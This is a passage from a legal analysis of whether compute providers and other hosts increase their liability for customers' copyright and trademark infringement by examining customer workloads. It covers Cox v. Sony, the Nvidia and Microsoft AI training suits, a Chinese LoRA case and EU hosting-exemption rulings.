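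Of these decisions, *Athos* is the most favorable to automated examination. If matching a film to its exact copy does not create knowledge, a classifier's report of a probable training run presumably does not either. But the court expressly offered no view on services with different technology. If a scan matched a customer's files to a known collection of pirated books, there would be fewer innocent explanations than for a matched film clip, and fewer still if a human analyst confirmed the match.

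The leading copyright treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, rejects the specific-knowledge requirement that YouTube and Vimeo relied on. In its view, actual knowledge concerns specific items, but a red flag can be general. An executive's awareness of a news article calling the site a den of infringement might then be enough to send the case to a jury. The judges in *Athos* doubted that this standard could work for a video host, which would have to search its site without knowing whether it had removed enough, but they found no need to decide the question. If courts adopted the treatise's view, broad surveys like YouTube's would become legally risky, and a compute provider would have a reason to avoid even estimating how many of its customers train on pirated data.

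### Hosts, security services and social networks

Akanoc Solutions was closer to a compute provider than the sites in the copyright cases above, which display users' material to the public. It rented out servers in California, mostly to customers in China, some of whom sold counterfeit Louis Vuitton bags from their websites. Louis Vuitton sent at least 18 notices, got no effective response, and sued for contributory trademark and copyright infringement.

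In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the jury's finding of liability against Akanoc and its manager, and set the damages at $10.8m. The judges compared hosting a website to leasing real estate and stressed that Akanoc could have switched the sites off. They also held that Louis Vuitton did not need to prove that Akanoc intended to help the counterfeiters, only that the company kept supplying them while it knew or had reason to know what they were doing. The case shows that a firm renting out servers can incur a large liability by ignoring what other people tell it. It is not evidence that examining customers increases liability, because Akanoc had not learned of the counterfeiting that way.

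Cloudflare's position was different because it did not host the infringing material. It protects websites from attack and stores temporary copies to make them load faster. In *Mon Cheri Bridals v. Cloudflare* (2021), two makers of wedding dresses sued it for serving sites that used their photographs to sell cheap imitations. A federal judge in California ruled for Cloudflare before trial. Removing its temporary copies would have left the originals online at the host, so its services did not contribute materially to the infringement, however much Cloudflare knew about it. A compute provider could not easily make the same argument, because it can stop a training run by switching off its machines.

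In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered what suppliers owe to victims when they know that wrongdoers use their services. An Islamic State gunman killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. His relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it.

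The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the Islamic State like everyone else, at arm's length and with indifference. The Court also considered knowledge and assistance together, so the less a defendant helped, the more clearly a plaintiff must show that it meant to help.

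The relatives did allege that Google reviewed videos before sharing advertising revenue with their creators, and so must have approved some from the Islamic State. The justices gave this little weight because the complaint did not show how many videos Google had approved or how much it had paid, so it could have approved just one video and paid $50.

*Taamneh* makes it harder to hold a supplier liable for knowing, in general, that bad people are among its customers. But it may protect compute providers less than social networks. The Court left room for liability when a supplier provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. A court could more easily infer that a supplier understood what it was helping with if the supplier had negotiated a 90-day lease of 20,000 AI chips with one customer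 than if it had provided a free social media account, which is a very routine service.

### Cox v. Sony

In copyright cases, lower courts still treated knowing about infringement and continuing to supply the service as enough for liability. A typical version of the rule, from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), made the operator of a computer system liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on the system and failed to take simple measures available to it to prevent further damage. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that this rule had converged with the conditions of the safe harbor. A service that lost the safe harbor because of what it knew would often be liable for the same reason.

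In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox Communications, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with warnings and could end in termination. Over the two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

Cox had also taken steps to avoid knowing more. In an earlier suit by the music company BMG, the evidence showed that Cox had deleted millions of notices from an enforcement firm called Rightscorp without reading them. Cox objected to the settlement offers in the notices, so avoiding liability may not have been its only motive. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit held that Cox had lost the safe harbor by failing to apply its policy against repeat infringers. It also held that BMG had to prove that Cox knew of the infringement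 or was willfully blind to it, not merely that Cox should have known.

In the record companies' own case, the jury found Cox liable and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1bn in total. Copyright damages can reach such sums because the statute sets them per work, at $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. For a training set containing 100,000 eligible books, damages would be between $75m and $15bn.

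The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It relied on evidence that Cox knew of repeat infringements, had traced them to particular subscribers and kept those subscribers to avoid losing revenue. Under that ruling, a provider that traced an infringement and then did nothing faced more legal risk than one that had never traced it.

The Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in just two ways:

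- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it marketed its software to people looking for pirated music.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though feebly, and internet access has many lawful uses. Continuing to serve particular subscribers while knowing they would infringe again was no longer enough to make a provider liable.

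Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability. Under her approach, a court can sometimes infer intent if a defendant was substantially certain of the consequences and went ahead. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice pointed to a household, a university or a hospital, and Cox could not tell who there had infringed or would do so again. A compute provider usually knows which customer controls a cluster. If it had also read the customer's files, it could come much closer to substantial certainty, so examining workloads would carry more legal risk under her rule than under the majority's.

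Her main objection was that the majority had removed services' incentive to terminate repeat infringers. Congress had offered them protection from liability for doing so, but a service that faces no realistic risk of liability does not need that protection. In her view, the majority had consigned the safe harbor to "obsolescence". According to the Mass Law Blog, she pointed out that Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under the rule Cox wanted.

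Justice Thomas replied briefly for the majority that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability", and that under section 512(l) a service's failure to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against its other defences. Congress therefore had not made services liable for failing to terminate infringers. This answers the record companies' legal argument but not Justice Sotomayor's point about incentives, because services can lack a reason to qualify for a defence that remains legally intact.

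In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson think the majority mischaracterised precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent", but that the decision's result was good on balance because it clarified a confused body of law.

### What Cox changes for a service that looks

Suppose the provider in the opening example opens the customer's files and finds the pirated books. Under the old rule, keeping the customer would probably have made the provider a contributory infringer. After *Cox*, that alone should not be enough, so knowledge exposes the provider to less liability in this part of copyright law than it did before. The provider also gains less by acting on what it finds. If it terminates the customer, it still loses the revenue, but it no longer needs the safe harbor to protect it from a claim that would fail anyway. *Cox* thus moves contributory copyright liability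 close to the intent-only rule in the earlier worked example, under which looking brought neither extra liability nor any reward.

Internet access providers have already benefited. The Supreme Court set aside a similar judgment against Grande Communications in April 2026, and Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away from Grande* reported that the labels gave up on the merits of that case in July. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reported that RCN, another access provider, described the suit against it as the last of its kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress might hold oversight hearings to find out whether such companies will now stop acting on notices.

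Firms that store customers' data have more reason to be careful than firms that only carry it. Ochoa expects storage firms to keep following the safe harbor's procedures, because the safe harbor also protects them against two kinds of claim that *Cox* did not address. A firm is directly liable if it makes or displays an infringing copy itself, and vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. Neither kind of liability requires knowledge or intent, so a firm cannot avoid either by not looking at what it stores.

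Under vicarious liability, a service can even be liable for failing to look. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that the file-sharing service could be liable for failing to use its ability to patrol its own system. Direct profit would be the harder element to prove against a compute provider. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A provider that rents out chips likewise charges the same whether the customer uses pirated or purchased books. Its defence would be weaker if customers chose it because it tolerated infringement.

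That was roughly the allegation against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" servers. DISH, an American television provider, said the company had ignored more than 500 notices about pirate streams, and won a $41.85m judgment after Virtual Systems failed to appear in court. The company later asked the judge to reopen the case in light of *Cox*. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that she refused, partly because *Cox* had not changed vicarious liability. Since nobody had contested the original claim, the ruling is little guide to how a vicarious claim against a host would fare at trial.

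A service's knowledge may also become relevant to its liability again in other ways. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let a photographer proceed with a suit against Twitter for allegedly ignoring more than 100 takedown notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the judge distinguished *Cox* because the company in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. In May, a judge in a different California federal court let authors proceed with claims against Nvidia over scripts that allegedly fetched pirated books for training. Both rulings came early in their cases, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

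Rub (2026), in *The Cox Shock*, predicts more of this. He argues that lower courts have repeatedly worked around the Supreme Court's copyright decisions, and he expects them to broaden direct liability, vicarious liability or inducement until services that knowingly help infringers are liable again. The judge in the Twitter case held that ignoring notices could itself make Twitter a direct infringer, which Rub finds strange. If he is right about the trend, a provider that examines a workload today and ignores what it finds could be judged years later under a stricter rule.

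A record of acting against infringement therefore still has some value. Batliner and Wilson (2026), in *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox. v. Sony Means*, note that Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that it did not intend infringement, and they advise technology companies to maintain such measures. But Cox won after terminating only 32 subscribers in two years, so a modest effort may be enough. The decision does not reward a provider for searching customers' files for unreported infringements.

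*Cox* interprets copyright law only. Other areas have their own rules about knowledge:

| Area of law | When a supplier is liable for a customer's wrong | Does ignorance protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement, after *Cox* | It induced the infringement or tailored its service to it | It hardly matters, since knowledge alone is not enough |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | It could supervise the infringement and profited directly from it | No |
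| Contributory trademark infringement | It induced the infringement, or kept supplying a customer it knew or had reason to know was infringing | Only if it had no reason to know |
| Inducing patent infringement | It encouraged the infringing acts, knowing that they infringed a patent | Yes, unless it was willfully blind |
| Aiding and abetting terrorism | It knowingly and culpably gave substantial assistance | Usually |

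The trademark rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982) and is almost the same as the copyright rule that the Court has now rejected. Ochoa expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule and appeals courts to disagree about the result. For now, *Akanoc* remains good authority in trademark cases, and a firm renting servers to counterfeiters could still be liable for counterfeiting it had reason to know about.

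*Cox* also does not change criminal law, state negligence law or the federal duty to report child abuse material, which begins when a provider has actual knowledge of the material. Justice Thomas was reluctant to extend secondary liability because the Copyright Act does not mention it. That reasoning is much weaker where Congress or a regulator has explicitly prohibited knowingly supplying certain recipients, as in export controls.

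## Court decisions on suppliers of AI training tools and computing

Copyright owners who object to AI training usually sue the developer, which chose the data and made the copies. In a few cases they have also sued a company that supplied software, computing or a platform. The main American cases against suppliers began before *Cox v. Sony*, which held that knowingly serving an infringer is not enough for contributory liability. The parties spent much of 2026 arguing over how much of those cases survived the decision.

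### Nvidia's download scripts

In March 2024, the novelist Abdi Nazemian and other authors sued Nvidia in a California federal court for training its own language models on pirated books. *Bad news for NVIDIA* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let them add claims against Nvidia as a supplier.

Nvidia supplied the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build and train language models. The authors allege that the toolkit included scripts (short programs) that downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile includes about 197,000 books copied from a pirate site. According to the authors, Nvidia worried that customers would find the download too slow, so it wrote code that could fetch and unpack the dataset's 30 files in about 70 minutes.

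A month before the ruling, NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that its toolkit was a general-purpose product, like Cox's internet service. It said customers could use the toolkit with licensed or public-domain text, or for speech recognition and biomolecular analysis. It also said that the download was optional, that a customer had to modify the script to use it, and that the authors suing the company had not identified any customer who did. It argued that a supplier induces infringement only by promoting its product for that purpose, and warned that the authors' theory could make suppliers of any general-purpose software, including cloud platforms, liable for what customers did with it.

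In *Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), filed the same day, the writers suing Nvidia answered that their claims concerned the scripts, not the whole toolkit. Nvidia had earlier compared the toolkit to Microsoft Word, which can open any document, copyrighted or not. The writers said a better comparison would be a version of Word with a function for importing pirated books.

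On May 5, 2026, Judge Tigar let the contributory claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a law firm's summary, sets out his reasons:

- **Knowledge.** Nvidia had allegedly trained several of its own models on The Pile before giving customers the scripts, so it knew more than that its product could be misused.
- **Inducement.** Writing and distributing code to download the copyrighted files could count as active encouragement. Advertising is one way to induce infringement, but a plaintiff does not have to prove it.
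- **A service tailored to infringement.** The judge looked at the scripts separately from the toolkit. As quoted in TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA’s Shadow Library Scripts ‘Have No Other Purpose’ Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026), he wrote that the authors alleged the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement".

In this ruling, the judge had to assume the authors' allegations were true. The authors still have to prove what the scripts did, why Nvidia wrote them and that customers used them to copy the books. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the two sides until February 2027 to finish gathering facts.

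The ruling matters to compute providers mainly because Judge Tigar judged one component by itself. A firm that only rents out machines supplies nothing like these scripts. But a firm that also offers ready-made datasets or training recipes could be liable for a single item in its catalogue, even if the rest of its service has many lawful uses. The law gives such a firm a reason to check its catalogue, because removing a bad item reduces its legal risk, and it can do this without opening any customer's files.

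The judge also treated knowledge as something the authors had to allege, so on his approach it is still necessary for liability, though after *Cox* it is no longer sufficient. Ignorance could therefore still help a supplier whose tool turns out to have no lawful use, although a company that wrote such a tool would have trouble claiming it didn't know what the tool was for.

The judge dismissed the claim of vicarious infringement, which requires control over the infringement and a direct profit from it, but allowed the authors to try again. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from using pirated books or that access to The Pile attracted customers. A compute provider would find it harder to deny control, because it can switch off the machines.

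*Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the authors suing Nvidia filed a new complaint on November 24, drawing on internal documents the company had handed over. The complaint alleges that Nvidia's file-sharing tools uploaded pirated books to other people and that the company shared 250 million pages with Adobe. These claims concern Nvidia's own distribution of books, so they do not depend on what it knew about its customers.

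### Microsoft's supercomputer

The claims against Microsoft are closer to a compute provider's situation. Newspapers and book authors are suing Microsoft and OpenAI before Judge Stein in a New York federal court. In a brief asking him to rule in its favor without a trial, Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI could gather enough data and had the engineers to use it, but lacked the computing power. From 2019, Microsoft provided the supercomputing infrastructure for training and running successive GPT models and made a large investment in OpenAI.

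The authors suing Microsoft allege that it designed and maintained a "bespoke" system on Azure, its cloud service, and "knew, or had reason to know" that OpenAI was infringing. They also allege that Microsoft would have learned through its technical work that the training data contained pirated books.

Before *Cox*, New York's federal courts accepted constructive knowledge in such claims, which gave a supplier some reason to examine what its customer was doing. *Cox* removed that reason by ruling out constructive knowledge as a basis for liability.

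The New York Times and the Daily News group of newspapers recognised that their original claims could not continue and asked to replace them with claims that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and tailored its services to that infringement. Daily News (2026) said that evidence already produced in the case supported both theories, but the description of that evidence is blacked out in the public version of the brief.

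On August 6, 2026, Judge Stein refused to allow the two theories to be added. As quoted in a later brief by Microsoft (2026), he reasoned that both had been available before *Cox* and that adding them now would mean reopening the investigation into Microsoft's intent. The newspapers then dropped their contributory claims against Microsoft. Those claims therefore ended because of timing, and the court did not decide whether Microsoft's conduct would have met the new test.

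The authors refused to drop their claim, so Microsoft asked the judge in September to dismiss it. The two sides disagree about what it means to tailor a service. The authors point out that Microsoft built the system specifically for OpenAI. Microsoft answers that it built the system for training language models, which is not always infringement. The authors state in their complaint that OpenAI could have used public-domain books or paid for licences, and it could have done so on the same machines.

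Microsoft seems to have the stronger argument, since the test in *Cox* is whether a service has substantial lawful uses, and a training cluster plainly does. If the judge agrees, a provider could build a cluster for one customer, maintain it and even learn about the pirated books without becoming a contributory infringer. Microsoft argues in its brief that *Cox* rejected liability based on continuing to provide infrastructure or technical help after learning of infringement. The provider in the opening example, which only leased 20,000 standard chips, would have an easier case than Microsoft.

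PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that in October the authors also accused Microsoft of infringing directly, by giving OpenAI copies of their books, and of being vicariously liable for the copies OpenAI made. Microsoft says it did no downloading, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026). Microsoft would not have a defence to either claim just because it hadn't looked at what OpenAI was doing.

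The vicarious claim is probably stronger against Microsoft than it would be against an ordinary compute provider. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in its customer, so it may profit from the customer's success in a way that a company charging by the chip-hour does not. A court could still ask whether that profit came from the infringement or from the business as a whole.

Judge Stein had already dismissed a different claim against Microsoft, in which news organisations accused it of removing copyright information, such as authors' names, from their articles. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that he did so because none of the allegations about Microsoft, including that it supplied the cloud system used for training, involved Microsoft removing this information.

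All the secondary claims also depend on whether OpenAI infringed. Microsoft argues that training a language model is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, and that the source of the copies is irrelevant. If Microsoft is right, nobody can be secondarily liable for the training. While the question is open, a provider that finds copyrighted books in a customer's files may not know whether it has found an infringement, just as Vimeo employees who recognised a song may not have known whether its use was infringing.

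### Claims about what chatbot users do

*Cox* has also ended claims that treated AI developers as suppliers to their own users. The newspapers had argued that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for helping any users who infringed copyright by getting ChatGPT to reproduce articles. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss these claims, and the newspapers dropped them.

*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, reproduces the orders. Judge Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims about users. CIR, another news plaintiff, had already filed a complaint without its contributory claim. Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, permanently lost its active claim but may be able to revive the part concerning newer models such as GPT-5, which the judge dismissed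 without prejudice. Eight months earlier, in an *Opinion and Order* (2025), the court had declined to dismiss Ziff Davis's contributory claim.

Plaintiffs led by Advance Local Media dropped a similar contributory infringement claim in another AI case. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims*, a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that most of the remaining claims will also fail, because evidence of inducement will be scarce and AI models have many lawful uses.

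These withdrawals show that experienced litigators thought their old claims were hopeless. They set no precedent, and judges did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to the facts. *Nazemian* is the main exception so far. It appears to be the first AI training case to apply the new standard, according to TorrentFreak, and its plaintiffs could identify something more specific than a general-purpose service.

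### The Ultraman platform

Courts in Hangzhou, China, reached a different result in a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A local company ran a website where users could upload pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an existing image model to draw a particular character or style. Users could share their add-ons, and others could generate pictures with them. Some users did this with Ultraman, and a company holding Chinese rights to the character sued the platform.

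The Hangzhou Internet Court did not treat the platform as a direct infringer, because users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons. It applied the Chinese rule that an online service is liable alongside its user if it knew or should have known of the infringement and failed to take necessary measures.

The court found that the platform should have known about the infringement because Ultraman is famous, the pictures and add-ons were easy to see on the site, and the platform earned money from the service. The court also found that the platform could have acted sooner, since it blocked the material after the lawsuit began. It ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision in December 2024. Unlike the American rulings, this was a final judgment based on evidence.

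An American court applying *Cox* might well have ruled for the same platform, since training image models has many lawful uses and hosting an infringing add-on does not clearly encourage infringement. The Hangzhou court counted it against the platform that it had failed to check what users were sharing, so the rule gave the platform a reason to check.

It is less clear how much checking the rule would require of a compute provider. The Hangzhou platform only had to look at its own public pages. A compute provider would have to open a customer's private files, which might be impossible if the customer used confidential computing. The decision is therefore a better guide for sites that let users publish models than for firms that rent out clusters.

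### Where the suppliers' knowledge came from

No court appears to have treated a compute provider's examination of a workload as the source of its knowledge. In each of these cases, the supplier's actual or alleged knowledge came from somewhere else:

| Supplier | What it supplied | Source of its knowledge | Would avoiding examination of customers have protected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Scripts for downloading a dataset | Its own earlier use of the dataset, as alleged | No |
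| Microsoft | A custom-built supercomputer and investment | Technical work on the system, as alleged | Not reliably before *Cox*, since having reason to know could be enough |
| Hangzhou platform | Tools for training and sharing image models | A famous character on its own public pages | No |

The lack of cases is weak evidence that examining workloads is safe for providers. If providers seldom examine workloads, plaintiffs will seldom have an examination to cite. Plaintiffs also have good reason to sue the developer first, because the developer made the copies and plaintiffs do not have to prove that it knew it was infringing. A provider's lawyer has no decision to rely on in judging whether a court would hold an examination of a customer's training data against the provider.

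The allegation about Microsoft's technical work comes closest. The authors inferred from the company's engineering role that it must have come across the books. If Microsoft's staff had written a report listing the contents of the training data, the authors would not have needed that inference. Under the old New York standard, such a report could have been among their best evidence. After *Cox*, it would not by itself establish contributory copyright liability, though it could matter under other laws that still depend on knowledge.

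The cases do support one part of the economic argument against examining workloads, namely that internal records can help plaintiffs. The new complaint against Nvidia draws on the company's own documents. In the news case, the court unsealed documents in which a Microsoft director described AI tools trained on news articles as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*. Neither company had created these records by examining a customer's workload. But a cautious provider could reasonably expect its examination reports to be used in the same way, and might limit what its engineers write down even where the law would not penalise it for knowing what they found.

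## European court decisions and the Good Samaritan debate

American law applies a different test to a host's liability for pirated books, counterfeit handbags and defamatory posts. Since 2000, the European Union has applied one test to all three. The host is protected until it learns that the material is illegal, and after that only if it acts quickly. If rented computing counts as hosting, this test covers almost anything illegal that a compute provider could find in a customer's files. *Cox v. Sony*, which made knowledge much less important in American copyright law, does not affect the European test.

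### The hosting exemption

The rule first appeared in Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive. It protects a service that stores information at a customer's request. The service is not liable for that information if it either

- has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, or
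- acts "expeditiously" to remove the information or block access to it after gaining that knowledge or awareness.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has since taken over this exemption, as its Article 6, almost word for word.

Wilman (2021), in *The EU's system of knowledge-based liability*, traces the EU rule partly to the American copyright safe harbor. He is a member of the European Commission's legal service but was writing in a personal capacity. Lawyers generally think the European version covers civil, administrative and criminal liability. It also lets anyone, including a researcher or a customer's former employee, give a host knowledge by sending a notice, whereas the American law reserves formal notices for copyright owners.

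A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. A claimant must still show that the host broke a rule, usually one of national law. A court can also order a host to end an infringement even while the exemption protects it from paying damages.

A host that examines customers' material could lose this protection in two ways. It might find something illegal, and would then have to act on it to stay protected. Or a court might decide that a host that inspects what it stores is too "active" to count as an intermediary. The second outcome would be worse, because the host could become liable for material it had looked for and missed. Something similar happened to Prodigy in New York.

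### Does looking make a host active?

In *Google France* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, added a neutrality requirement that Article 14 does not mention. Louis Vuitton and other companies had objected to Google selling their trademarks as advertising keywords, which let sellers of imitations advertise beside the search results. 5RB's case summary, *Google France, Google Inc. v Louis Vuitton Malletier*, reports that the Court allowed Google to use the exemption only if its role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Taking payment did not by itself make Google active.

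A compute provider that opens its customers' files is hardly passive, so a strict version of this test would give it a strong reason not to look. But the test had a weak basis in the Directive. The Court took it from recital 42 in the preamble, which concerns services that transmit information or store it briefly to speed up transmission, rather than hosting. The test also fits badly with the exemption's second condition, which protects hosts that gain knowledge and act on it. If knowledge alone made a host active, that condition would protect nobody. Wilman notes that Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court in its next major case, strongly criticised the apparent demand for strict neutrality.

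That case was *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), in which the cosmetics company sued eBay over sellers who infringed its trademarks. The court held that eBay became active if it helped a seller promote an offer or improve its presentation, because this help gave it knowledge of the offer or control over it. Storing offers, setting the terms of sale, taking a percentage and providing general information did not make eBay active.

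Even then, eBay would lose the exemption only for the offers it had helped with, whereas Prodigy became responsible for every message. Under the European rule, a provider whose engineers helped one customer prepare its training data could lose protection for that customer's data, but not for other customers' data.

The CJEU considered detection tools ten years later, in *Youtube* (2021), better known as *YouTube and Cyando*. The case arose from two German lawsuits. Frank Peterson, a music producer, had sued YouTube and Google, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which operated the file-hosting service Uploaded. YouTube ran software that recognised copyrighted material, and the German court asked whether such measures made YouTube's role active.

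The CJEU held that a host does not lose its liability exemption by taking measures specifically against infringement. It reasoned that otherwise the exemption would exclude every service that took such measures, a result the judges evidently thought absurd. The ruling removed much of the risk that *Google France* had created for hosts that scan content.

The ruling's implications for human examination are less clear. The judges also relied on the fact that neither company created, selected, viewed or monitored users' uploads. A compute provider that ran a classifier over power readings would be in much the same position as YouTube. If the provider assigned an analyst to read a customer's training data, its position would be different, although the Court's reasoning about services that fight infringement would still help it.

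### Does looking give a host knowledge?

On this point, the Court's case law is less favorable to hosts that look for illegal content. In *L'Oréal v. eBay*, the Court held that a host can become aware of illegality "in one way or another", including through an investigation on its own initiative. It repeated this in *YouTube and Cyando*.

A host's own findings may be stronger evidence of awareness than outside complaints. The Court accepted that a complaint might be too vague or poorly supported to make a host aware of illegal material, so national judges have to assess what it contained. The Court did not add this qualification for a host that "uncovers" illegal material itself. If a compute provider's analyst writes a memo naming pirated files, the provider would struggle to argue that the memo was too vague to act on.

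In *L'Oréal*, the Court also decided how much a host must infer from what it sees. A host loses its protection against damages if it knew of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have recognised the illegality, and then failed to act quickly. This standard resembles constructive knowledge, except that it considers only facts the host already had. Like the American "red flag" test, it therefore leaves an advantage to hosts that stay ignorant.

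*YouTube and Cyando* narrowed the standard further. Knowledge must concern specific material whose illegality is either established or "readily identifiable". General awareness that some users infringe copyright is not enough, and neither is the fact that a platform automatically indexes uploads, lets people search them or recommends them. A complaint must contain enough information for the host to see that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

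If the provider in the opening example were subject to these rules, the power readings would not give it knowledge, since they show only that the customer is training a model. If the provider opened the files and found a complete copy of a well-known pirate library, a diligent operator would presumably recognise the problem. A folder of ordinary e-books would be harder to judge. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the copyright owner has not objected, and the provider might not know whether either condition was met. Many finds would probably fall into this middle ground, where the provider has reason to worry but has not clearly lost its protection.

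*YouTube and Cyando* also contains one rule that penalises hosts for doing too little. Peterson and Elsevier had argued that the two platforms themselves infringed copyright by making works available to the public. The CJEU held that a platform can be directly liable for this if it knows, or ought to know, that its users generally share works illegally but does not adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Such a platform also cannot use the hosting exemption. YouTube's detection software therefore counted in its favour as evidence of credible action against infringement.

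The rule put Cyando at greater risk. Elsevier said that 90–96% of the files available on Uploaded were illegal, while Cyando said that copyrighted works made up only 1.1% of the files people accessed. The Court left the German judges to resolve the dispute, but said that failing to take suitable measures would count more heavily against a platform used mainly for illegal sharing.

This gives public file-sharing sites a much stronger reason to examine what users upload than it gives compute providers. The rule applies only when users make works available to the public, and a customer that trains a model on books in private storage has not done that. The rule would matter to a provider if customers were using its storage to distribute pirated datasets.

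### What a court can make a host look for

Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive, now Article 8 of the DSA, bars states from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. European courts therefore cannot remove the advantage of ignorance by requiring every host to search.

SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians and other authors, tested this limit by asking a Brussels court to make Netlog, a social network, filter everything its users uploaded. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such an order in *Judgment in Case C-360/10* (2012) because a filter covering all users would have been general monitoring. The filter would also have failed to balance copyright fairly against Netlog's freedom to run its business, its users' right to data protection, and their freedom to send and receive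 information.

The preamble to the Directive allows narrower monitoring obligations "in a specific case", and lets states impose reasonable duties of care on hosts to detect certain kinds of illegal activity. In 2019 the Court accepted that Austrian judges could order Facebook to remove copies of a post they had found defamatory. By analogy, a judge could probably order a compute provider to check one named customer's storage for a particular dataset, but not to scan every customer's storage for pirated books.

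The ban on general monitoring also limits how far judges can extend the diligent-operator standard. A ruling that a diligent host would have searched all its customers' files would impose general monitoring through damages liability. This limit weakens the incentive a constructive-knowledge rule would otherwise give providers to examine workloads. European judges can fault a provider for missing a problem in facts it already had, but they have much less room to fault it for facts it never collected. How much hosts examine therefore depends heavily on what they choose to do.

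### The argument over a Good Samaritan clause

By 2017 the European Commission wanted platforms to do more voluntary searching, and hosts worried about the consequences. National courts disagreed about when a host became active, and the CJEU had not yet ruled on detection tools.

The Commission tried to reassure hosts that year in its Communication on tackling illegal content online. As quoted by Out-Law News, it took the view that proactive measures, including automatic tools and tools that block re-uploads of removed material, "do not in and of themselves lead to a loss of the liability exemption". However, a platform that gained knowledge through such measures would have to act on it quickly. The Commission gave similar guidance in a 2018 Recommendation. Neither document bound the courts, so a cautious lawyer could not rely on them for much.

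Some scholars wanted legislation instead. Joan Barata proposed a Good Samaritan principle for the DSA in a 2020 paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and Wilman cites Christina Angelopoulos as another supporter. They were concerned that the neutrality test put hosts that searched for illegal material at greater legal risk than hosts that ignored it, because a judge might consider searching an active role.

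Jan Bernd Nordemann advised the European Parliament against a Good Samaritan clause. Aleksandra Kuczerawy, a legal scholar, doubted that the proposed kind of clause would be a true Good Samaritan clause. It would settle whether a host that searched for illegal material was still eligible for the liability exemption, but anything the host found would still give it knowledge. The host would then have to decide quickly what to remove, and the safest decision would often be to remove lawful material along with the illegal.

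Wilman explains that hosts lean towards removal because keeping a disputed post can lead to a claim for damages or even criminal liability, while removing it seldom costs them anything. A single post earns the host very little, the user is unlikely to sue, and the host's terms usually limit what the user could recover. He cites two American studies of takedown notices, in which 31% and 70% raised substantive questions. Those notices came from outsiders, so the figures do not show how often a host's own searches lead it to remove lawful material.

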